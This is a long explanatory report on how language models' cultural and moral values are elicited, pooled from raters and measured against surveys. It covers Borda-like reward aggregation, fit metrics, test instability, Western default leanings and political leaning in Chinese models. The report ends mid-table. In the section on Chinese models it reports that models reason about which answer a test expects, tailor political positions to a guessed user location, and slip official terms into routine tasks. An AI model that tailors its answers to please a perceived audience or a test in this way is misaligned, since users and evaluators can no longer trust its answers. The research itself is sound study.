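Participants' priorities depended on the subject. On law and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total weight). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115), so no single ranking of the two values could fit both subjects.

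The 53% may understate how well questionnaires can work. The test compared only values that participants had already selected as relevant to the case, and these are harder to order than a relevant value and an irrelevant one. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to assign each selected value to one of Schwartz's ten types. "Protecting people's privacy", for example, could count as self-direction or security, and every wrong assignment pushes the result toward 50%. Still, even a considerably better result would leave a developer guessing in many cases.

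Ratings of answers are closer to real use, but people can rate an answer highly for many reasons. Yao and colleagues studied comments that a sample of 200 users wrote in 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Users cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring an answer in only 11.4% of the comments. They cited helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and good writing in 17.4%. The share citing value agreement rose from 5.7% for the quarter of answer pairs with the most similar values to 15.5% for the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the values grew further apart.

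The 11.4% probably underestimates how much values matter. PRISM asked people what an ideal conversation would have looked like and what was good or bad about the one they had, so they had no particular reason to mention their values. Someone may also call an answer helpful because it takes her side. PRISM separately asked participants to rate their reasons for choosing a model, but this analysis used their free comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into categories. A rater who prefers a clear, accurate answer written from the other society's point of view can still end up teaching the model that society's values.

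Even an answer that someone writes herself may not reveal her reasons. In one Re3Culture question, neighbours want to pressure residents into setting their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Two Singaporeans wrote that it should be a personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources responsibly second, while the other ranked people's freedom to run their own lives first. They might well disagree about a legal limit, but a model trained only on their answers would have no basis for predicting that.

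Re3Culture therefore records how participants rank the relevant values as well as what they answer. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers to be consistent with the values their writers had selected. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%. This suggests that the order matters, although only 34.9% of the answers clearly reflected the exact order. The 95.3% is partly a result of the procedure, because participants ranked the values before writing and reviewers returned answers that didn't fit the ranking.

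The values that participants could select also came largely from language models. Models answering as members of 22 cultures, and models given no cultural role, produced more than half a million statements of principle, which software grouped into 396 values with names such as "maintaining social harmony and stability". Each question came with a short list of these values. Participants could add their own, but people answering a dozen questions will often settle for something on the list. Re3Culture's answers come from real people, but because language models had a large part in choosing the questions and wording the values, the answers may hide exactly the differences that the models don't capture.

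### How pooling ranks the answers

After collecting the ratings, the company has to combine them. In standard preference tuning, a reward model gives each answer a single score, no matter who is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) showed that when raters differ in ways that aren't captured in the reward model's inputs, this can rank answers as a Borda count would. A Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

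The link between reward models and the Borda count is easiest to see when raters compare every pair of answers equally often. The usual reward model predicts that a rater will prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))), where u is an answer's score. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the scores rank the answers by total wins. When a rater ranks three answers, the top answer gets two wins, the second gets one and the third gets none, which are the points a Borda count would give them.

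Take three replies to the man who asks about his mother:

- X tells him to find out what she wants before doing anything else.
- Y suggests a family meeting that includes her.
- Z advises him to take her into his own home.

Suppose everyone in A ranks them X, Y, Z, and everyone in B ranks them Y, Z, X. The company recruits 100 raters and doesn't record where they come from.

| Raters | X | Y | Z | Winner |
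| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 from A, 10 from B | 180 | 110 | 10 | X |
| 60 from A, 40 from B | 120 | 140 | 40 | Y |

With 90 raters from A, X wins easily, and people in B get the reply they like least. If the company then tunes the model strongly toward high scores, users in B will get X almost every time.

With 60 raters from A, X would beat either of the other replies by 60 to 40 in a straight vote. Y wins the count instead, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank X last. That could be a sensible compromise, and some people would prefer it to majority rule. But nobody at the company decided to compromise, and X would have won if the raters had not also seen Z, a reply that nobody ranks first.

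The result also depends on who is recruited. In this example, X wins if more than two-thirds of the raters come from A, and Y wins if fewer do. A manager who hires 70 people from A instead of 60, perhaps because they are easier to find, changes the advice for families in both societies.

### Keeping the groups separate

The company could avoid much of this by recording each rater's society and fitting separate scores for A and B. X would then rank first for A and Y for B, whether the company had hired 10 raters from B or 40. The number of raters would affect how accurate each ranking is, but it would no longer determine which society's preference prevails.

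Separate scores would help even if the company wanted a single assistant for everyone. The company could see that X is the last choice in B, while Y is the first choice there and the second in A. It would choose Y under a rule that protects the group with the worst outcome, even with 90 raters from A, and X under a rule that follows the larger group. It would have to pick one of these rules and defend it, whereas if it pooled the scores, it would make the choice without anyone noticing.

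Researchers can group judgments by culture only if the dataset records who gave each one. Kirk and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for including little information about their raters, and their PRISM dataset links every rating to a profile of its rater. Re3Culture also keeps individual answers, so other researchers can regroup them by age or region instead of country.

Even if the company separates the societies, the same problem can arise within each one. Older and younger people in B may disagree about Z, and their pooled scores would again depend on how many of each the company hired. Dividing the raters into more groups reveals more of these disagreements but leaves fewer people in each. If the company has only ten raters from B and divides them by age and sex, it may have to rely on two or three people to represent all of B's older women.

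## How cultural fit is measured

After tuning its assistant on ratings from A and B, the company will want to know how well the assistant fits each society. Most researchers would give the model the questions from a value survey, compare its answers with those of people in a country, and report a correlation or a distance. This is quick and cheap because the survey organisations have already interviewed the people.

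A cultural fit score is hard to interpret without the exact prompt, because the wording changes what the score measures. A question that names no country measures the model's default answers. "How would someone from Japan respond?" measures the effect of cultural prompting, and "What do most people in Japan think?" measures whether the model can describe Japanese views.

### Comparing averages

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If xᵢ is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the country's average answer, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all questions, then

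r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Because the formula subtracts the mean from each set of ratings, a model that rated everything two points more acceptable than the country did would still score 1.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, used this method on 20 models. They asked each model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about them, and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). They then compared the scores with World Values Survey averages for 19 topics in 55 countries. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western regions.

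These high figures show that models can describe moral opinion, but not that they act on it. The correlation is also calculated across all topics and countries together. People in most countries condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model could achieve some of that correlation without knowing anything about a particular country. The results also depend on the survey. Llama 3.3 70B scored well below GPT-4o on the World Values Survey (0.75 against 0.89) but almost the same on a Pew Research Center survey (0.879 against 0.880).

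### Comparing distributions

A model's average answer to a question can match a country's average even when the model never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 on a four-point scale and half answer 4, while the model answers 2 and 3 equally often. Both averages are 2.5.

The Jensen-Shannon distance picks this up because it compares the share of answers that each option receives. Let Pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, Qᵢ the model's share, and Mᵢ the average of the two. Then

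distance = √(½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ))

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the example, M is ¼ for every option. Wherever P or Q is above zero, it is ½, which is twice M, and log₂ 2 is 1. Both sums therefore equal 1, and so does the distance.

This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 1, a model that always answers 2 scores no better than one that always answers 4. Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows all three measures for the divided country and adds a second model, which always answers 1.

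| Model's answers | Gap between averages | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | Steps to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.5 |

The model that gives the middle answer fits better by two measures and worse by the third. Neither model would represent the country well, since the middle answer expresses a view that nobody there holds and the other model's answer leaves out half the population.

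Much of the work on answer distributions goes back to GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built at Anthropic. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The dataset contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the researchers compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each option with the share of respondents in each country who chose it. They defined similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, averaged over the questions.

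One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was far more one-sided than any of these populations, including Americans, although its answers were fairly close to theirs overall.

Averaging over questions can also hide large errors. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would respond, its answers became more similar to Russians' overall. But it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable", which only about 31% of Russians had chosen. The researchers warn that the surveys were not designed for language models and may measure something different in them than in people.

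A model could match the distribution of people's answers on every question and still combine answers in ways that people don't. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but a model's answers to those two questions might not be linked. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, checked whether four small models reproduced such links, treating each run of the questionnaire as one respondent. The setup with the best average fit to American answers was a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, but its pattern of links was 1.62 away from the American one on his scale, while the countries he compared were 0.64 to 0.95 apart from each other.

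The measured fit also depends heavily on technical settings. When the same Mistral model sampled its words at random according to their probabilities, its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022, about the same as the difference between Western countries. When it always chose the most probable word, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

### Khan and colleagues' tests

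A fit score is of little use if an irrelevant change to the test would have produced a different one. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions that survey-based evaluations make:

- **Stability:** the score reflects the model rather than the design of the test.
- **Extrapolability:** a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
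- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective.

They tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

To test stability, they used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had a four-point scale and complete data for 15 countries. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked the models for either the option's number or its full text. All five models changed some of their answers. The average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the list of options could therefore change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

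Khan and colleagues also tested the preferences that models reveal when doing a task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs as pairs, with the two letters expressing opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then judged 100 pairs per dimension. The researchers varied whether the models compared the two letters or rated each separately, how many points the scale had, whether the models had to give reasons first, and whether they acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

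On the researchers' measure of effect size, asking for reasons changed ratings by 0.770 for long- versus short-term orientation but by only 0.015 for power distance. The hiring manager role also made a considerable difference for long-term orientation. However, the prompt described the manager's employer as "focused on improvement and progress", which may favour a long-term outlook, so this result is weaker evidence of instability than the effect of reversing the options.

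To test extrapolability, the researchers had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries and used an algorithm to group the countries by their scores. They repeated the grouping with only some of the six dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the groups resembled the full grouping hardly more than chance would predict. The same was true of real survey data, so the result is mostly a reason not to judge any culture by a few dimensions. Each model answered for only a fifth of the countries, so some groups may reflect which model answered.

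Steerability seemed to fail badly when Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and the human answers from a country was 6.14 times the average distance between the human answers from two countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimized on half of the questions. The researchers concluded that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than a model prompted to represent it.

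That conclusion needs care because GlobalOpinionQA averages people's answers within each country, while the model gave a single option per question. Averages lie closer together than individuals do. If 80% of variation is within countries, as Taras and colleagues found for Hofstede-style values, a real person is typically about 1.4 times as far from their own country's average as two countries' averages are from each other. By that standard, 1.94 is a poor fit, but not wildly unlike a real person's.

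The 6.14 is harder to explain. Two countries typically differ by at least 0.114, so a value of 6.14 would put the model's typical answer at least 0.7 away from a country's average on a scale from 0 to 1. A mix-up over the direction of the scale could explain some of that distance.

### Leaving out "no preference"

Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows how a single design choice can create a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, after making it choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one of 11 countries with saving a person from another. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but when a five-point scale offered "no preference" in the middle, it chose that every time.

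This undermines the claim that the model has a settled ranking of nationalities, but the forced choices are still informative. A system that has to allocate a scarce resource can't always answer "no preference", and a preference that appears only when it must choose could still harm someone. A chat assistant can decline to rank people's lives or set out both sides, so a test with a neutral option is usually closer to how it is used.

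### Newer models and steadier rankings

All five models that Khan and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) seems to be the closest thing to a retest. They gave 12 models the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most of the others were small or older. They varied the tone of the instructions and the description of the imagined respondent, and separately repeated an identical prompt ten times.

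In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the spread between models. A change of tone moved one small Mistral model by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, but barely moved a small Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable also varied across wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

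The ratio also rises when models give similar answers, so a high value means that the survey doesn't separate the models from each other, not necessarily that it can't separate them from a country. The broad result was more stable than the details. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of the twelve models, and all ten landed in the self-expressive half of the map. The other two refused too many questions. On this evidence, a survey can show which way a model broadly leans, but not whether it is closer to Denmark than to Sweden.

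Other researchers have found more stability. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) analysed six prompt wordings separately and found that wording had a measurable effect, but a smaller one than the cultural topic and the type of population. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) replaced survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. They counted how often each of 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the secular option over the religious one, or autonomy over obedience.

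The models' ranking stayed mostly the same when the researchers changed the language or the randomness of the answers. Between English and Russian, the rank correlations were 0.90 for autonomy versus obedience and 0.79 for secular versus religious choices. The ranking was less stable when the models' role changed, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.35. Models also chose the secular or autonomous option less often when acting as someone's agent (57.3%) than when judging someone else's behaviour (79.7%).

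These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues' findings, because models can stay in the same order when their scores change. If a new format adds 0.2 to every model's score, the order stays the same but the nearest country may change. The company mainly needs to know whether its assistant fits B, which it can't learn from a ranking of models. GYROval has no human results.

Its design may also exaggerate the stability. The options always appeared in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically, the secular or autonomous option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would rank high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of the pilot's size or the models it used. They also didn't test different wordings of the same scenario.

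### Whether the questions measure the same thing

Even a stable score may mean something different for a model than for a person. A questionnaire can be used to compare groups only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that respondents who hold a value equally strongly are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) applied this condition to personality tests for models. *Position* (2025) argues that we can't treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's until someone has tested for measurement invariance.

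One way to test the condition is to ask about the same trait in opposite directions. Someone who strongly agrees that children should obey their parents should tend to disagree that children should decide for themselves. A respondent who agrees with both may tend to agree regardless of what the statement says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire that contains many such opposite statements.

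People who scored high on items worded one way tended to score low on items worded the other way, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that scored high on one set tended to score high on the other too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a habit of answering toward one end of the scale explained 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people. The habit was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. The study tested personality and attitudes to risk, so the figures may differ for values, but a value survey with few reversed questions could not reveal the same problem.

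Translating a survey can also change its results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' scores differed by 5–20% between translations of the same item. If the company surveys its assistant in B's language and gets a better fit than in English, the assistant may have different priorities in that language, or it may only be reacting to stronger or weaker wording in the translation.

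The human data may not meet the condition either. Didenko and colleagues recount a disagreement over whether surveys like these must show strict invariance before anyone compares countries. Welzel and others consider the requirement excessive, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring it distorts conclusions. Sokolov found that Welzel's own index of emancipative values was not fully comparable across countries. So even if a model matches a country's numbers exactly, we may not know whether people there meant the same thing by their answers as people elsewhere.

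### Stated answers and behaviour

The company ultimately cares about what its assistant does when a family asks for help, and survey answers seem to be a poor guide to this. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of open models in which the typical rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. In two other studies they cite, the values that models expressed correlated at most about 0.3 with how the models rated particular actions or behaved in a donation task. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in people.

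Free text can also contain answers that a survey doesn't offer as options. CDEval, an earlier test with two options per question, also let GPT-4 answer freely, and five of the six answers checked favoured neither side. An assistant that recommends a family meeting and also tells the son to find out what his mother wants might do well in both A and B, but a forced choice would put it on one side.

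*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) calls its survey questions a proxy for cultural alignment. It proposes testing whether a better survey fit improves practical work, such as summarising policy documents or comparing different countries' accounts of an event. Until someone shows that it does, a good fit score is weak evidence of realized value, which depends on what happens when people use the system.

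To measure that more directly, the company could collect real requests from families in B, have the assistant answer them at length, and ask people there to judge the advice. It would have to vary the wording of the requests, since free-text answers may be as sensitive to wording as survey answers. The judges should include parents in the mother's position as well as the sons and daughters who use the assistant.

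## What models express when no society is named

The company that wants an assistant for A and B will probably start from an existing model. That model already answers the man who asks about his mother, even if he doesn't say where he lives. The further these default answers are from what people in A and B would want, the more work the company has to do.

In an early study from 2023, Atari and colleagues treated a GPT model as an additional country in the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, IT Brief New Zealand reports. The model's answers resembled those of Western populations. That model is now several generations old, but most later comparisons have also found a Western lean.

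### Where the default answers fall

In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the survey's questionnaire to 25 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed them on Inglehart and Welzel's map. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one were in the self-expressive half, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were beyond Sweden.

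Talkie, which was trained on text published before 1931, was the exception. It was more conservative and less secular than the other models, but less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. None of the 25 models reflected the values of those two regions. The Russian magazine Profil adds that none matched the outlook of most Muslim countries either.

"Western" is therefore only a rough description of the models' lean, since some models fall outside the range of national averages. People can still hold similar views. Many Swedes are more secular than the average Swede, and a model that falls beyond Sweden's average may answer much like a young graduate in Stockholm or São Paulo.

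The models don't seem to match the American public very well. Transformer Lab, a software company, compared versions of GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and Qwen with the World Values Survey. Its co-founder Ali Asaria told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that his team had thought models trained in the United States would obviously have an American bias. The results suggested Canadian values instead. This is plausible because Americans are traditional for a rich country, but models' survey scores vary too much to support such a precise match.

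The secular and self-expressive lean is probably not just a product of multiple-choice questions, since Zhang and colleagues also found it in models' replies to everyday prompts.

Models differ in which values they emphasize. In Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots*, a researcher describes a comparison from February 2025 in which Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek were especially concerned with following rules, while other chatbots put more weight on self-direction. The researcher mentions culture as a possible influence, since Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. But Claude is American, so country of origin can't be the whole explanation.

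### Whether another language brings other values

Suppose the 25-year-old with the job offer writes to the assistant in her own language. One might expect the advice to change, because the model learned that language from texts its speakers wrote, which express their values.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It used 13 questions that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study word identically. Each asks how far an action, such as divorce or taking a bribe, can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The study put the questions to the model in the languages the surveys had used in each country, ten times per language, and averaged the answers.

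If a country had several survey languages, its score weights the model's answers in each language by that language's share of interviews. For Switzerland, the weights are about 70% for German, 25% for French and 5% for Italian.

The model's answers varied between languages, though related languages did not reliably produce similar answers. But the variation didn't match the differences between societies. The answers fit English-speaking and Western European countries best, even though the model was answering in each country's local language.

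Vicario and colleagues also measured how far apart countries are morally:

distance = √((1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are two countries' scores on question i, and n is the number of questions. They calculated the distance for every pair of countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's. WEIRD countries were often closer to non-WEIRD countries in the model's answers than in people's. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

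The convergence came mainly from questions about sex, family and medical ethics:

| Actions | People's answers | GPT-4o mini's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Mostly disapproving, with some tolerance | Near-total condemnation in almost every country's languages |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Wide variation, with more acceptance in WEIRD countries | Clustered in the range of WEIRD countries |
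| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Wide variation within both groups of countries | Also overlapping between the groups |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | Often near the middle of the scale, with large differences between countries |

The paper contradicts itself about the second and third rows. For the second, one passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but the discussion implies that it is more permissive. The discussion's version makes more sense, because people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these behaviours and the model's answers cluster around theirs. For the third, the results describe the model as consistently more permissive than people outside WEIRD countries, but the discussion finds no strong distortion between the two groups.

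Part of the problem is that different societies can share a language. The surveys used only Spanish in Argentina, Chile and Guatemala, so the model's scores for those countries are necessarily the same. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so Kenya's score consists mostly of the same English answers that make up 98% of the American score, and the two scores could hardly have differed much. We can therefore learn little from a poor fit in a country like Kenya about what the model learned from that country's writers.

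Language can strongly affect answers to other kinds of question. Didenko told Profil that in his research the language of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. For example, answers about happiness were more often positive in Italian and more restrained in German. The company therefore has to test its assistant in the languages people will use, but it can't assume that translating the interface will give it local values.

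### Which countries models choose to talk about

Models also show a kind of default when a question doesn't specify a place. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados wrote 1,320 such questions on 66 subjects and translated them into 24 languages. One asks what values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to choose the place. They gave the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model then identified the places each answer referred to, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264 items.

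Most models usually referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such references ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among the other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often and two mentioned the United States most often, while Gemini mentioned both equally often.

The pattern depended heavily on the language:

| Language of the question | References to countries where it is official | References to Japan | References to the United States |
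| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 31% | 2,893 | Counted as official |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 |
| Spanish | 66% | 843 | 588 |
| Basque | 78% | 132 | 144 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 |

In English, models referred to Japan almost eight times as often as to China. In languages with little text online, they mostly referred to the language's own region. Japan fell to third place on politics and fourth on history, while South Korea, which models otherwise rarely mentioned, came third on media and entertainment.

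These numbers measure attention, not values. A model that picks Japan and then describes Japanese family life hasn't advised anyone to live that way.

The attention a model gives to some countries over others can still have practical effects. If a user asks how families care for ageing parents and half the examples come from Japan and the United States, the user may never hear how families in Ghana or Peru do it.

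### Models built in China

Models from different countries differ most clearly on politics. In an analysis reported by PsyPost, differences in how models portrayed political figures largely matched where the models came from. Western models were more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability and economic control and were more critical of dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured supporters of free markets.

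More recent tests give less clear-cut results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October. Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended, politically sensitive questions about China and scored the replies from −1 to 1. A reply counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, supported government authority, or described the government in terms that look positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. The middle of the scale therefore isn't neutral between China and the West.

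Chinese models sometimes criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its reply with "Yes" and listed the main areas. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated official Chinese positions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did. When those models leaned toward the government, they usually did so by endorsing its position.

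Most models, including American ones, gave replies more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The gap was much larger in Chinese models. Replies were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in the Traditional script common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Ozerov suspected that the models were using the language to guess which perspective the user expected. To check, he added an instruction saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models then gave replies more favourable to China if the company was in mainland China than if it was in the United States. This supports his suspicion, at least for those models, since the questions hadn't changed.

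Censorship may also contribute, because it limits what people can publish in a language. Waight and colleagues (2026), cited by Ozerov, found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with low press freedom when answering in that country's language. In such countries, using the local language may bring a model closer to the government's views but not to those of most people there.

The results also depended on what the models were doing. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more about which answer the test expected. Chinese models typically refused less and showed less pro-China lean when given the software that coding agents use. But political positions also appeared in routine tasks. In some of these, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

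A model can share a society's political positions without sharing its other values. Qwen 3.6 Flash comes from a Chinese company, yet it landed beyond Sweden on *The Economist*'s map. A model could follow the official line on Taiwan and still give the 25-year-old thoroughly individualistic advice about her parents. Someone in China who wanted advice that fits her family might not get it from a Chinese model.

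### Text, tuning, raters and safety training

The company wants to know which stage of training produces the default lean, because it can hire different raters and rewrite their guidelines but can't change what people have published. There are four common explanations, and some have better evidence than others.

The most familiar explanation is that Western and English-speaking authors wrote a disproportionate share of pretraining text. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) notes that researchers often use this imbalance to explain why models perform better on some languages and cultures than on others. That concerns the information models have about cultures, though, and a model can have little information about a society without expressing any particular view on divorce.

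Talkie is more direct evidence that training text affects a model's values, since it was trained on older text and gave more conservative answers. But it is a single model, and its developers may have tuned it differently from the others. Isolating the effect of the text would require comparing models that differ only in their training text.

Another explanation is that the lean comes from tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared training stages to see when models begin to concentrate on a few countries, and found the first clear signs after supervised fine-tuning, not during pretraining. This is good evidence that an imbalance can arise after pretraining, and it counts against attributing every cultural pattern to the pretraining text. The study measured which places models mention, so it doesn't establish that moral views arise at the same stage.

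Comparing training stages is also difficult because a base model hasn't learned to follow an instruction such as "choose the place yourself". Some of the difference between it and a tuned model may come from how each handles the prompt.

Ozerov also compares Qwen models before and after other developers fine-tuned them to reduce their pro-China lean. Some of the tuned versions endorse official positions less often, but the original lean still shows at times. Later tuning can therefore change a political default without entirely replacing it. The comparison doesn't show whether the original lean came from Chinese text or from Alibaba's own tuning.

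A more specific version of the tuning explanation attributes a model's values to the people who rate its answers. Didenko told Profil that Western companies often outsource the comparison of answers to countries with cheaper labour, such as India, where people value collectivism more. As a result, he said, an "American" model reflects Indian values. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, by contrast, are tuned in Russia. In his view, they reflect the values of staff at Russian technology companies, who prefer flat hierarchies and are more willing than most Russians to argue with a boss.

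Profil gives no data connecting the raters to either result, so this is conjecture. It also fits poorly with the surveys, which place American models far on the side of self-expression. We would hardly expect that if Indian collectivism had shaped them so strongly. Raters usually work from guidelines, and a rater in Bangalore following instructions from California may teach a model the views of whoever wrote the instructions. The part about Russian technology workers is easier to believe, because it doesn't require raters to override the text and the guidelines.

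The last explanation is that safety training makes answers cautious and uniform. Il Post says chatbots are trained to give cautious, generic answers, though persistent questioning can produce more categorical ones. The near-total condemnation of bribery and fare dodging that Vicario and colleagues found looks like the result of such training. Developers have good reason to stop an assistant from excusing bribes, but little reason to preserve differences between countries in how many people excuse them.

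In the same study, however, GPT-4o mini was more permissive of political violence than people were, even though people almost everywhere reject it and one would expect safety training to produce firm condemnation. The model's answers also varied widely between countries. Vicario and colleagues suggest that its answers depend heavily on how it interprets "political violence", which can mean anything from a riot to an assassination. They tested only the finished model, so they couldn't separate the effects of safety training from those of the text it was trained on, and they say that the causes of its moral profile are not yet understood.

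## Asking a model to answer as a member of a society

Cultural prompting means telling the model which society it is dealing with. It is the cheapest way for the company to change its assistant's default answers, and it needs no retraining.

### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt is written in the local language and names no society. A prompt can also name a country or describe one person by age, education, occupation and similar facts (a demographic profile). It can include examples too, such as a few survey questions answered by someone from the society.

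A prompt can name a country without making clear how the model should use that information. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of prompt. A user who writes "I am from Jordan" gives the model information about themselves but doesn't say whether it should adapt its answer. "Answer as if you are from Jordan" is a request to play a role, and "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" is a request for a forecast.

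On a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old is old enough to drive, all three should lead to the same answer. On a question about values, it's less clear that they should. If the 25-year-old with the job offer mentions her country, she may want advice that suits it, or she may only be explaining why she needs a visa.

Some researchers and companies go further and have models fill in questionnaires or take part in focus groups in place of people. The usefulness of these simulated respondents depends on how closely they resemble the people they stand in for.

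### Naming a country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) is the early benchmark for cultural prompting. Five OpenAI models answered the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map, first as an average human being and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For every model except GPT-3, the researchers averaged the answers over ten wordings of that description. They then measured the distance on the map between each model's position and each country's.

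| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a better fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
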